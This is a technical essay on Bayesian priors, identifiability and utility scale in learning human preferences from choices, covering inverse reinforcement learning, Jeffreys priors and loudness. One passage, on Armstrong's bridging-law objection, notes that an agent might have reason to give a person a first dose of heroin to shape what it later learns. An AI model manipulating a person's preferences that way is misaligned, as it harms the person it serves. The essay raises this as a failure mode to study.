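Along any sequence of situations, the potential added on entering each one cancels when the person leaves it. Only the starting term remains, so $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action available in $s$ loses the same amount, so the choice probabilities do not change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change, except multiplying by a positive constant, can alter the best behaviour in some environment.

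Suppose the person takes a tram to the concert, with $\gamma=0.9$, and we assign the tram a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The new reward adds 4.5 for boarding and subtracts 5 for getting off. Discounted to the time of boarding, that 5 is worth 4.5, so the two changes cancel. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the person's choices whether they enjoy boarding trams and regret leaving them, or are indifferent to both.

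Each situation has one free number, so a flat prior over such rewards has at least as many unidentified directions as there are situations. Restricting rewards to depend only on the current situation removes most of these directions in many environments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which only an additive constant remains unidentified.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir suggested the improper prior $P(R)=1$ over all reward vectors, but left open whether it gives a proper posterior. If the process never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward in every state adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every $Q$ value and changes no choice. By the argument above, this prior never gives a proper posterior, whatever the expert does.

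### What richer data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows, for several kinds of data, what would remain undetermined about a reward function even if the data were unlimited. The table omits rewards for impossible events, which none of these kinds of data constrain.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
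|---|---|
| Noisy choices of actions, $\beta$ known | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next situations without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories, $\beta$ known | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting situation |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories, $\beta$ known | Nothing |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting situation, and multiplication by a positive constant |

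Noise helps here because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how far apart two options are, whereas error-free comparisons of histories give only their order. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The result for fragments also requires comparisons between single steps and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine an additive constant in the reward, because adding $c$ to every reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount.

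Later work has extended these limits more than removed them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping and rewards for events of probability zero remain undetermined in general spaces of situations and actions, including continuous ones. In games, where each player's behaviour depends on the other's, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering the exact reward from a single pair of strategies can be impossible, and aims instead for a reward that approximately preserves a player's best responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) needs added constraints to rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, which would make all behaviour equally good.

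Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless in the original environment if the model of behaviour is right, because every reward compatible with the noisy choices ranks all plans the same way there. But if the discount factor or the effects of actions differ by any amount, the learned reward can be as wrong as their measure of distance allows.

In the tram example, suppose the agent learned the shaped reward with $\gamma=0.9$ and then plans with 0.89. The rewards for boarding and getting off canceled at 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave a net reward of $(0.9-0.89)\,\Phi=0.01\,\Phi$. With a potential of 5 this is negligible. With a potential of 1,000 it is 10, and the agent may send the person on tram rides for their own sake. The choices never ruled out a potential of 1,000, and a flat prior over potentials gives almost all its weight to values larger than that.

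### Fixing a convention

The usual fix is to keep one hypothesis from each set that predicts the same choice probabilities. Requiring the utilities to sum to zero removes the free additive constant, and requiring a weight vector to have length one prevents a change in the scale of the weights from being offset by a change in $\beta$. Whether a posterior exists then depends on the data and on the prior over the remaining hypotheses.

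The designer's convention for fixing the constant doesn't affect the predictions, because setting $u(C)=0$ and setting the utilities to sum to zero both lead to the same flat prior over differences.

The prior $1/\beta$ on the scale gives an improper posterior even when the weight vector is fixed to length one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the likelihood of $N$ choices between pairs approaches $2^{-N}$, the probability of getting them from fair coin tosses, and $1/\beta$ has infinite mass near zero. A flat prior on $\beta$ has finite mass there, and it gives a proper posterior if the data are strongly connected.

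A convention gives the agent no information about the person. If Ana's and Ben's utilities each sum to zero and have length one, an agent that adds them assumes that the two care equally strongly about their evenings, which their choices cannot show. When the agent averages over several hypotheses, the convention for scale also affects how much each one counts in the decision.

Conventions for potentials can hide even more. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour $\pi$, in a version of the noisy-choice model where people expect to go on choosing noisily:

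$$r_t(s,a)=\log \pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s)$$

The designer can choose any function $\nu$ that is zero at the end, and each choice gives exactly one reward. The paper uses a preference for sparse or low-rank rewards to choose among them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead uses a normalisation to select one.

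The simplest convention would be $\nu=0$, which makes the reward for an action the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the data perfectly, but in a new environment the agent would keep reproducing the person's old habits, regardless of their consequences there.

### Proper priors along an unidentified direction

With a proper prior on all the unknowns, the posterior always exists. But the likelihood $L(a)$ cancels from the agent's beliefs about $t$ once $a$ is given:

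$$P(t\mid a,\text{data})=\frac{L(a)\,P(a)\,P(t\mid a)}{L(a)\,P(a)}=P(t\mid a)$$

Choices do not change these conditional beliefs, however many are observed. Sosa and colleagues give the corresponding condition for improper priors: the posterior is proper if and only if the posterior for $a$ and the conditional prior $P(t\mid a)$ are both proper. A designer can therefore keep a flat prior on utility differences if the prior on the level is proper.

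An agent's beliefs about an unidentified quantity can still change, which can make the agent seem to have learned more than it has. Suppose the utilities of the concert and the walk have independent normal priors centred on 0, and the choices eventually show that the concert is ahead by 2. If both priors have variance 1, the agent estimates the utilities at 1 and $-1$. If the concert's prior has variance 4 instead, the estimates are 1.6 and $-0.4$, so their average has risen from 0 to 0.6. The person behaved identically in both cases, but the agent revised the concert's utility more in the second because the designer had been less sure about it.

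*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes this route, in which data inform an unidentified parameter through its prior connection with an identified one. But in the example with variances 4 and 1, the standard deviation of the average of the two utilities never falls below about 0.9, however long the agent watches.

With a proper prior, some quantities in a nonidentified model always have the same distribution before and after the data, a drawback Poirier (1998) describes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*. In the example, $u(A)+4u(B)$ is one such quantity. Making the prior very wide does not remove this drawback. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) cite a warning by Gelfand and Sahu that nearly improper priors give ill-behaved posteriors in such models, while very informative priors dominate the inference.

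### Trading values for a theory of behaviour

Everything so far has assumed that people choose higher-valued options more often than lower-valued ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

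Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who goes to the concert every evening may love concerts and plan well, value nothing and go out of habit, or hate concerts and reliably pick the worst option. If the pair $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for each reward function what $p$ would do for its negative.

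When people act optimally, observing them in more environments resolves some of the ambiguity about their rewards, but it may not help here. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the agent already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. Even then, for any plan the agent adopts, some reward function it can't rule out makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can turn any description of the behaviour into "this person always does this, and values nothing" or "this person values doing exactly what they do", so these pairs are close to the simplest possible. A pair most people would find reasonable is more complex, they argue, because it has to specify which of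 our habits are biases and how strong each one is.

That last step is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments such as how much people disagree about what is rational. It could be wrong. If brains represent something like a reward and plan for it, the shortest description of human behaviour might include the reasonable pair. But the argument about reversed values would still hold, because turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes only two minus signs. A simplicity prior may give one of these pairs more weight, depending on the programming language, and the data will never change the ratio of their weights.

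The rationality parameter $\beta$ is a simple example of the problem. Suppose $\beta$ is either 1 or $-1$, where $-1$ means that the person tends to choose what they value less, and let the prior on the utility difference be flat. After the person chooses the concert five times and the walk once, an agent certain that $\beta=1$ is 97% sure that they value the concert more. An agent that started with even odds on $\beta$ is 50% sure, and more choices will never change this. An agent that started 99% sure that $\beta=1$ is 96% sure that the person values the concert more, and more choices can raise this to at most 99%.

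This failure can occur even with a proper prior. Mindermann and Armstrong bound every reward between $-1$ and 1, and the posterior in their setting can be proper yet remain split between opposite values.

### The link between behaviour and preference

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020), Armstrong concluded more generally that such a prior is "of little use", because nearly all of the problem lies in how to update it. An agent cannot read preferences directly off behaviour, so it needs a *bridging law* that connects the two.

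The usual assumption is that people know their own reward function and pursue it with some random error. Armstrong objects that this is false and gives bad answers for almost any prior. If a person who has been given heroin asks for more, an agent using this assumption counts the request as evidence that they value heroin. The agent may even have reason to supply the first dose and so influence what it later learns. An assumption that allowed for biases and imperfect self-knowledge would be true, but too vague to support an update until somebody specified the biases.

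A joint prior over reward functions and behaviour can supply the missing link between them. It assigns a probability to each combination of the two, so observing behaviour changes the probabilities of the reward functions. Armstrong accepts this but adds that such a prior is essentially the same as the extra assumptions that the 2018 result required.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related point about *assistance games*, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it does not know. The designer of such a game has to assume a particular connection between rewards and behaviour. The machine can then use that assumption to update consistently, but if the assumption is wrong, it will consistently learn the wrong values.

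Armstrong's objection is therefore to priors over preferences alone, and no Bayesian calculation uses one alone. The formula for the likelihood already contains a theory of behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong write it as

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until someone chooses $P(p)$. The Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$ puts all of that probability on one planner. A designer who uses it with a flat prior over utilities has avoided assumptions about what people want by making a very strong one about how they act.

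The agent stuck at 50% shows that we cannot be equally noncommittal about planners. Mindermann and Armstrong call the assumptions that break the tie *normative*, because they define what counts as acting well, and point out that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want. One such assumption, raised in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. That could be wrong too, since people misjudge their own futures. Another option is to learn the theory of behaviour from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

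## How the choice of parameters changes what counts as ignorance

Choices cannot determine the constant or the scale of a utility function, so the designer fixes both by convention. A flat prior over the remaining hypotheses still depends on how the designer parameterizes them. For the concert (A) and the walk (B), the designer can label each hypothesis by the utility difference $x$ or by the probability $\theta$ of choosing the concert. Each value of $x$ corresponds to exactly one value of $\theta$, but a prior that is flat in one is not flat in the other.

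### Flat in utility or flat in probability

A density measures probability per unit, so it changes when the units do. The mass in a short interval must be the same under either label, which gives the change-of-variables rule:

$$p_x(x)=p_\theta(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{dx}\right|=p_\theta(\theta)\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

Raising the choice probability $\theta$ from 50% to 60% requires the utility difference $x$ to increase by 0.4, while raising it from 89% to 99% requires an increase of 2.5. A prior that is flat in $x$ therefore gives the second range about six times as much weight as the first, while a prior that is flat in $\theta$ weights them equally.

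If $p_x$ is constant, then $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1}$. This is the Haldane prior, the $a=0$ case of the symmetric beta family $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$. The prior that is flat in $\theta$ has $a=1$, and the Jeffreys prior has $a=1/2$. After $w$ choices of A and $l$ of B, the predicted chance of A is $(w+a)/(w+l+2a)$, as if the agent had already seen $a$ choices of each option.

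| Prior | $a$ | After 3 of 4 choices of A | After 1 of 1 | After 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in utility difference (Haldane) | 0 | 0.75 | No posterior | 0.750 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.748 |
| Flat in choice probability | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.745 |

The choice of prior has a large effect after one evening but very little after a hundred. The three priors differ in how common they make strong preferences. Before any data, the flat prior on $\theta$ gives a 2% chance that the person picks the same option at least 99% of the time, while the Jeffreys prior gives a 13% chance. The Haldane prior puts infinite mass on such people and only finite mass on everyone else.

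Whelan points out that the Haldane prior, treated as the limit of proper beta priors, gives probability zero to any record containing both options, but these are the only records from which it yields a posterior.

### Conventions and coordinates

For a prior that is flat over utilities, the convention that fixes the free constant made no difference to the predictions. It can make a difference under other labels. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model use *strengths*, $e^{u(A)}$ and $e^{u(B)}$, instead of utilities. A prior that is flat over both strengths has density $e^{u(A)+u(B)}$ over the utilities, and the convention now decides what this implies for $x$:

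| Convention | Weighting of $x$ | Chance of A after five choices of A and one of B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities sum to zero | Constant | 83% |
| $u(B)=0$ | $e^{x}$ | No posterior |
| $u(A)=0$ | $e^{-x}$ | 67% |

Whelan treats the flat prior on strengths as equivalent to the flat prior on utilities because the density of the prior on strengths depends only on the sum of the utilities. The two priors are equivalent under the first convention but not under the other two.

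In the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox, conditioning a density on an exact equality can give different answers in different coordinates. *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems* (Mosegaard and Curtis, 2024) illustrates this with waves crossing two blocks of material. If the density over the two wave speeds is flat, requiring the speeds to be equal gives a flat density over the common speed. If the same starting density is first expressed in terms of slowness, which is one divided by speed, then requiring the slownesses to be equal and converting back gives a density proportional to the square of the speed.

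They conclude that Bayes' theorem is inadmissible for physical parameters. That seems too strong for preference learning. An observed choice has positive probability, so updating on it gives the same result in every parameterisation as long as the prior follows the change-of-variables rule. The result can depend on the parameterisation when the designer imposes an equality, such as $u(B)=0$.

### The Jeffreys prior and its price

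Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 a rule that gives the same beliefs whichever parameterisation the designer starts from. It uses the *Fisher information*, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how much an observation is expected to reveal about the parameter. For one choice, the slope with respect to $x$ is $1-\theta$ if the person picks A and $-\theta$ if they pick B, so

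$$I(x)=\theta(1-\theta)^2+(1-\theta)\theta^2=\theta(1-\theta).$$

The Jeffreys prior is the square root of the Fisher information, or $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ per unit of $x$. Converting it to a density over $\theta$ gives $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, the beta prior with $a=1/2$. The rule gives the same prior for any other parameter $y$. Changing from $x$ to $y$ multiplies the slope of the log-likelihood by $dx/dy$, so it multiplies the information by $(dx/dy)^2$ and its square root by $|dx/dy|$, as the change-of-variables rule requires. The prior integrates to $\pi$, so it is proper.

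The drawback is that the Jeffreys prior depends on how the designer plans to ask about preferences. If the person rates the utility difference $x$ directly, with normal noise of known variance, the Fisher information is the same at every $x$, so the Jeffreys prior is flat and improper. A different type of question can give a prior with a different shape, even though the person and the quantity being learned are the same.

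The Jeffreys prior also depends on the rule for when to stop asking questions. Suppose the agent keeps offering the choice until the person first picks the walk, and let $\theta$ be the probability that the person picks the concert. The expected number of questions is $1/(1-\theta)$, so the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta)^2)$ and the prior is proportional to its square root, $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}$. If the person picks the concert three times and then the walk, the agent predicts a 78% chance of the concert next time. If the designer had instead planned exactly four questions, the same choices would have given 70%.

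With three options, the prior depends on the number of comparisons of each pair, $n_{ij}$. Write $M_{ij}=n_{ij}\theta_{ij}(1-\theta_{ij})$ for the information from one pair. The information about the two free utility differences is a two-by-two matrix, and the square root of its determinant is

$$\sqrt{M_{AB}M_{AC}+M_{AB}M_{BC}+M_{AC}M_{BC}}.$$

If the plan never compares A with C, only the middle term remains, and the A–B and B–C differences are independent under the prior. If the plan leaves out C, the expression is zero everywhere and there is no Jeffreys prior for all three options. Whenever the plan links the options, the prior is proper, because the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, and each of those square roots has a finite integral.

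A proper prior solves the problem posed by people who always make the same choice. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 NBA season, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the team's ability relative to the San Antonio Spurs was minus infinity, but standard software reported $-19.24$, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning.

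Kosmidis and Firth proved that multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior always makes the estimates finite, provided the comparisons determine all the free parameters, and pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. But for any fixed set of comparisons the estimates can take only finitely many values, so the usual confidence intervals will miss a person's true preferences if they are extreme enough.

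Whelan gives a simple example of how the prior depends on the planned comparisons. Suppose a person chooses twice between A and B. Under the two-option Jeffreys prior, each of the two mixed sequences (A then B, or B then A) has probability 0.125. If the designer adds a third option, C, and builds the prior as if every pair would be compared equally often, each mixed sequence has probability about 0.108, even if nobody ever compares C with anything. Adding C therefore raises the predicted chance that someone who chose A once will choose it again from 75% to 78%.

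The information is harder to calculate when earlier answers determine later questions. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, study school assessment in which judges compare pieces of work in pairs. They note that the expected information generally cannot be computed when pairs are chosen adaptively, so they use the information in the comparisons that took place.

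In simulated assessments of 100 pieces with 20 comparisons each, the Jeffreys penalty and three alternatives all reduced bias substantially when pairing was random. When the schedule paired pieces with similar numbers of wins, the Jeffreys penalty and two of the alternatives no longer did. The only method that still worked added a small, equal number of imaginary wins in each direction between every pair. An agent that picks its own questions would face the same difficulty, and might have to change its prior whenever its question plan changed.

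### Whelan's four requirements

Whelan wanted to rate sports teams on their results alone and set out four requirements for a prior. The prior should stay the same if two teams are swapped, or if the meanings of winning and losing are swapped. It should also be proper, and a team that plays no games should not affect beliefs about the others.

| Prior | Swapping options | Swapping wins and losses | Proper | Dropping an uncompared option |
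|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in utilities (Haldane) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jeffreys, equal comparisons of every pair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum entropy, based on pairwise probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dirichlet, equal parameters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent, identical normal priors on utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Dirichlet prior is a distribution over strengths that sum to one. With three options and all its parameters set to 1, it makes strong dislikes about three times as likely as strong favourites, although it seems neutral because it is flat over the possible sets of strengths and makes every pairwise choice probability uniform. It gives a 14% chance that one option falls more than 2.3 units of utility below both of the others, and a 4.5% chance that one option rises that far above both. If the designer instead recorded which option the person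 rejected and applied the same prior to the rejections, strong favourites would be more likely than strong dislikes by the same ratio.

The fourth requirement matters more for an agent than for a sports league because the options an agent could list have no natural limit. A designer may include three ways to spend an evening or three thousand, and under the Jeffreys prior that choice affects what the agent believes about the concert and the walk.

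Normal priors and a related logistic family meet all four requirements, but in each the designer must still choose one number, the typical size of a utility.

### Maximum entropy and simplicity

Another approach is to choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out it is. The usual formula for the entropy of a density over $\theta$ is $-\int p\ln p\,d\theta$, and the flat density maximises it. The same formula has no maximum for densities over $x$, because widening a distribution always raises its entropy, so this approach also depends on the choice of parameter.

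The repair is to measure spread relative to a *base measure* $\mu$:

$$-\int p\,\ln\frac{p}{\mu}\,dx$$

The entropy of $p$ relative to a base measure $\mu$ is the same in every parametrization if $\mu$ transforms as a density. But when the only constraint is that the total mass is one, the maximum is at $p\propto\mu$, so maximizing this entropy just gives back the base measure the designer supplied. The method is therefore more useful for adding information to a base measure than for choosing one. For example, if the designer specifies the mean and variance of $x$, a flat base measure in $x$ leads to a normal distribution.

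Whelan's base measure for several options is flat in the pairwise choice probabilities, subject to the model's constraints on them. It leads to the maximum-entropy prior in the table, which also fails when one adds an uncompared option, because going from two options to three raises the probability of each mixed sequence from 0.167 to about 0.187. The Jeffreys prior lowers that probability, so the extra option makes the person look less decisive under the maximum-entropy prior but more decisive under the Jeffreys prior.

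Simplicity priors replace the choice of coordinates with a choice of language. If a hypothesis's shortest description in that language is $k$ bits long, it gets a weight of $2^{-k}$. If no complete description is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most one, so the prior can cover infinitely many hypotheses and still be proper.

Description lengths depend on the language, however. A utility difference of exactly 1 is short to write down, but the matching choice probability, 0.731058…, is long in a language without the exponential function. For general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that program is 100 bits long, changing the language could change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of $2^{100}$ or more. If the hypotheses are utility differences of 1 and $-1$, it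 takes about 150 observed choices on average to offset a factor of $2^{100}$.

### Reward weights, rewards and policies

When a person acts over time, the designer can put a flat prior on several different things, including the weights on features of a situation, as in Brown and Niekum. Suppose a reward depends on a single feature, "there is music", with a weight anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. A flat prior gives a 50% chance that the weight is more than half its maximum size. If the designer accidentally lists the feature twice, the effective weight is the sum of two flat weights, which is more likely to be near zero, and the chance that it is more than half its maximum size falls to 25%.

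The designer could also put a flat prior on the rewards themselves, or on the $Q$-values, the long-run values of actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on each expected reward function corresponding to exactly one set of optimal $Q$-values when rewards are discounted and the environment is known. It searches over $Q$-values, which is easier, but keeps its prior on rewards.

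The two flat priors can differ a lot. Suppose a person is either at home or in town, and each day can stay put or move to the other place. Each of the four combinations of place and action has its own reward, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. A *policy* says what to do in each place, so there are four policies.

| Best policy | Flat over rewards from $-1$ to $1$ | Flat over a bounded range of $Q$-values |
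|---|---|---|
| Stay wherever you are | 3% | 25% |
| Move every day | 29% | 25% |
| Go home and stay there | 34% | 25% |
| Go to town and stay there | 34% | 25% |

Under the flat prior on rewards, staying put in both places is rarely best, because even a small difference between the places adds up over many days and makes it worth moving to the better one. The flat prior on $Q$-values treats the two actions in each place symmetrically, so all four policies have the same probability of being best.

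*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that a flat prior over a cube of rewards can favour some policies over others, and calls this a bias. Its own priors instead bound the long-run value of each situation and how far each action falls short of the best one, and they give equal weight to every policy the expert might follow under the assumed model of behaviour.

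These priors depend on the environment and the model of behaviour, so a prior that is neutral in one environment may not be neutral in another. If the designer treats them as beliefs about the person, a new tram line would change what the agent believes about the person's values before the agent had seen any behaviour. The paper responds that it uses the priors only to average over the rewards that fit the behaviour, not as beliefs.

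In the model where people expect to go on choosing noisily, that average is, up to rescaling, the log-frequency reward obtained by setting $\nu=0$. In the paper's simulations on a grid where the direction keys had been reversed, the resulting agent tended to replay the expert's original key presses. Being neutral about policies therefore did little to help the agent infer the purpose of the expert's behaviour.

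### Comparing two models of the person

The constant in front of an improper prior is arbitrary. It cancels within one model, as the common factor did in the example with three hypotheses, but not when the agent compares two models.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether the person has any preference between the concert and the walk. Under model $M_0$ they choose at random, so $x=0$. Under $M_1$, $x$ can be anything, with weighting $c$ per unit. The person has chosen the concert five times and the walk once. The ratio of the probabilities the two models give to these choices is the *Bayes factor*:

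$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M_1)}{P(\text{data}\mid M_0)}=\frac{c\,B(5,1)}{(1/2)^6}=\frac{c/5}{1/64}=12.8\,c$$

With $c=1$ and even prior odds, the agent is 93% sure that the person has a preference. If the designer instead measures utility in Elo points, the chess scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, then one unit of $x$ is about 174 points. A weighting of 1 per point makes the Bayes factor about 2,200, and the agent is 99.96% sure. The posterior within $M_1$ is the same in both cases.

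*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) notes that an analyst could choose the constants to make either model win. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) accepts improper priors for estimating parameters within a model when the posterior is proper, but not for comparing models this way.

Bounding the prior does not solve the problem. If $x$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, then $c=1/(2R)$, and the probability that the person has a preference is 39% for $R=10$, 6% for $R=100$ and 0.6% for $R=1{,}000$. A designer who widens the range to avoid prejudging the strength of the preference can therefore make the agent nearly certain that there is none. Llorente and colleagues warn that even a proper prior can be highly informative in this way if it is very spread out.

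### Repairs and their limits

One group of fixes uses part of the data to make the prior proper. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) calls the resulting Bayes factor a *partial Bayes factor*. For choices, the smallest usable training sample is one concert and one walk, which turns the flat prior on $x$ into a flat prior on $\theta$. The other four choices, all concerts, then give a Bayes factor of $(1/5)/(1/16)=3.2$. The prior's arbitrary constant cancels, so the units no longer matter.

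However, *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out that the result can depend on which observations the agent trains on. Suppose the person rates the utility difference twice, giving 2 and 4, with noise of variance 1. If the agent trains on the 2 and tests on the 4, the odds in favour of a preference are 775 to 1, but swapping them reduces the odds to 1.9 to 1.

*Intrinsic Bayes factors* average over the training samples, so the designer has to choose which average to use. Here the arithmetic mean is 389, the geometric mean 39 and the harmonic mean 3.8. Betancourt, Clare and Pericchi (2026), in *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors*, avoid this choice by taking the most extreme value that any training sample, real or imaginary, could produce. In this example, the odds for a preference are at most about 5,700 to 1 whichever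 average is used, though most averages are far lower.

A *fractional Bayes factor* trains the prior on a fraction of the whole likelihood instead of on particular observations, so the designer chooses a fraction rather than a sample. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) describes both this method and training on particular observations as ways to turn an improper prior into a proper one. Neither helps when the person has always chosen the concert, because no part of that record makes the flat prior proper.

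Another fix is to use improper priors only for parameters that appear in both models, so that the same constant cancels, and proper priors for the rest. Betancourt and colleagues trace this advice to Jeffreys. *Bayes Factor Consistency for One-way Random Effects Model* (2013) mentions the objection that a shared parameter may mean different things in the two models.

The choice of parameters can matter a lot when an agent compares values of the rationality parameter $\beta$. Suppose two models put the same flat prior on the utility difference $x$, but one sets $\beta=1$ and the other $\beta=2$. Each free utility contributes a factor of $1/\beta$ to a model's weight, so the agent favours $\beta=1$ by two to one, whatever the person chooses. With 11 options there are ten free utilities, and the odds are 1,024 to one. A prior flat over $\beta x$ would instead give even odds.

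The remaining option is to use a proper prior for every parameter the models do not share. The table gives the odds that the person has a preference, starting from even odds.

| Prior or repair | Five concerts, one walk | Five concerts, no walks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in $x$, weighting 1 per unit | 12.8 | Infinite |
| Flat in $x$, weighting 1 per Elo point | 2,200 | Infinite |
| Flat in $x$ between $-100$ and 100 | 0.064 | 16 |
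| Flat in $x$, trained on one choice of each option | 3.2 | Not available |
| Flat in $x$, trained on a third of the likelihood | 1.3 | Not available |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Flat in choice probability | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The last two priors give finite odds for both records, and the odds do not depend on the units of utility. The odds are also fairly close under the two priors, although one assigns about six times as much probability as the other to a person having near-certain preferences.

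## How the scale of utility functions enters decisions

The standard way for an agent with a posterior over a person's utility functions to decide what to do for them is to maximise expected utility. The agent scores each option under every hypothesis, multiplies each score by the hypothesis's probability and adds up the results. The answer also depends on the scale of each utility function, which the probabilities leave out. Doubling every utility in one hypothesis doubles that hypothesis's effect on the total, even though the preferences it describes, including those between gambles, stay the same.

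Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to H1, under which the person prefers the concert to the walk by 1 unit, and 10% to H2, under which they prefer the walk by 20. If the less preferred option has utility 0, the concert scores $0.9\times1=0.9$ and the walk scores $0.1\times20=2$, so the agent picks the walk. If the designer had written H2 with a gap of 1, the walk would have scored only 0.1 and the agent would have picked the concert. The person's choices can't show which version of H2 is right, because the version with the smaller gap predicts the same choices when the rationality parameter $\beta$ is larger.

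### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, combine probability and scale into a single number. For each hypothesis $h$, let $s_h$ be the difference between its highest and lowest utility, and let $v_h$ be the same utility function stretched or shrunk to run from 0 to 1. Then $u_h=s_hv_h+\min u_h$, and the expected utility of a plan $a$ is

$$\sum_h P(h)\,u_h(a)=\sum_h P(h)\,s_h\,v_h(a)+\sum_h P(h)\min u_h.$$

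The last sum is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect the decision. Dividing the rest by a constant doesn't affect the decision either, which leaves the agent maximising $\sum_h L(h)\,v_h(a)$, where

$$L(h)=\frac{P(h)\,s_h}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,s_{h'}}$$

is the *loudness* of the hypothesis. In the example, the products are 0.9 and 2, so H1 has a loudness of $0.9/2.9=0.31$ and H2 has 0.69.

Loudness also affects whether the agent should find out more before acting. Suppose it can ask a question that reveals the true hypothesis, but asking subtracts 0.2 from its payoff on the scale from 0 to 1. Asking then gives $1-0.2=0.8$. With loudnesses of 0.31 and 0.69, acting at once gives 0.69, so the agent should ask. With both scales set to 1, acting at once gives 0.9, so it shouldn't.

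Loudnesses add up to one, but they are not degrees of belief. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that they depend on how the designer normalises the utility functions. An agent forecasting the person's next choice should still give H2 a weight of 10%, not 69%. Given a particular hypothesis about values, the agent's beliefs about the rest of the world are the same under either set of weights.

New evidence $D$ changes loudness through the same likelihoods as probability:

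$$L(h\mid D)\;\propto\;P(h)\,P(D\mid h)\,s_h\;\propto\;L(h)\,P(D\mid h).$$

If the person makes choices that are ten times as probable under H1 as under H2, the probability of H1 rises from 90% to 98.9% and its loudness from 31% to 82%. The agent now picks the concert. The odds for H2 calculated from loudness remain 20 times the odds calculated from probability, however much evidence arrives. A designer could therefore specify the loudnesses directly and update those, without separating them into probabilities and scales. This works only if the scales stay fixed while the agent learns.

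### Proper probabilities with improper loudness

The weights that hypotheses carry in a decision can be improper even when their probabilities are proper. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, numbered $k=1,2,3,\ldots$, with probabilities $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, which sum to one. Under hypothesis $k$, the utility gap $s_h$ between a concert and a walk is $2^k$, in favour of the concert when $k$ is odd and the walk when $k$ is even. The probability halves and the gap doubles from each hypothesis to the next, so every hypothesis has weight $P(h)\,s_h = 1$ and the total weight is infinite.

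The arithmetic resembles that of the St. Petersburg game, described in *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, 2024). A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2^n$ dollars if this takes $n$ tosses. The expected payoff is $1+1+1+\cdots$, which is infinite. For the agent, the expected advantage of the concert is $1-1+1-1+\cdots$, which has no defined sum. The running total alternates between 1 and 0, but it grows without limit if the terms are reordered to take two odd-numbered hypotheses for every even-numbered one.

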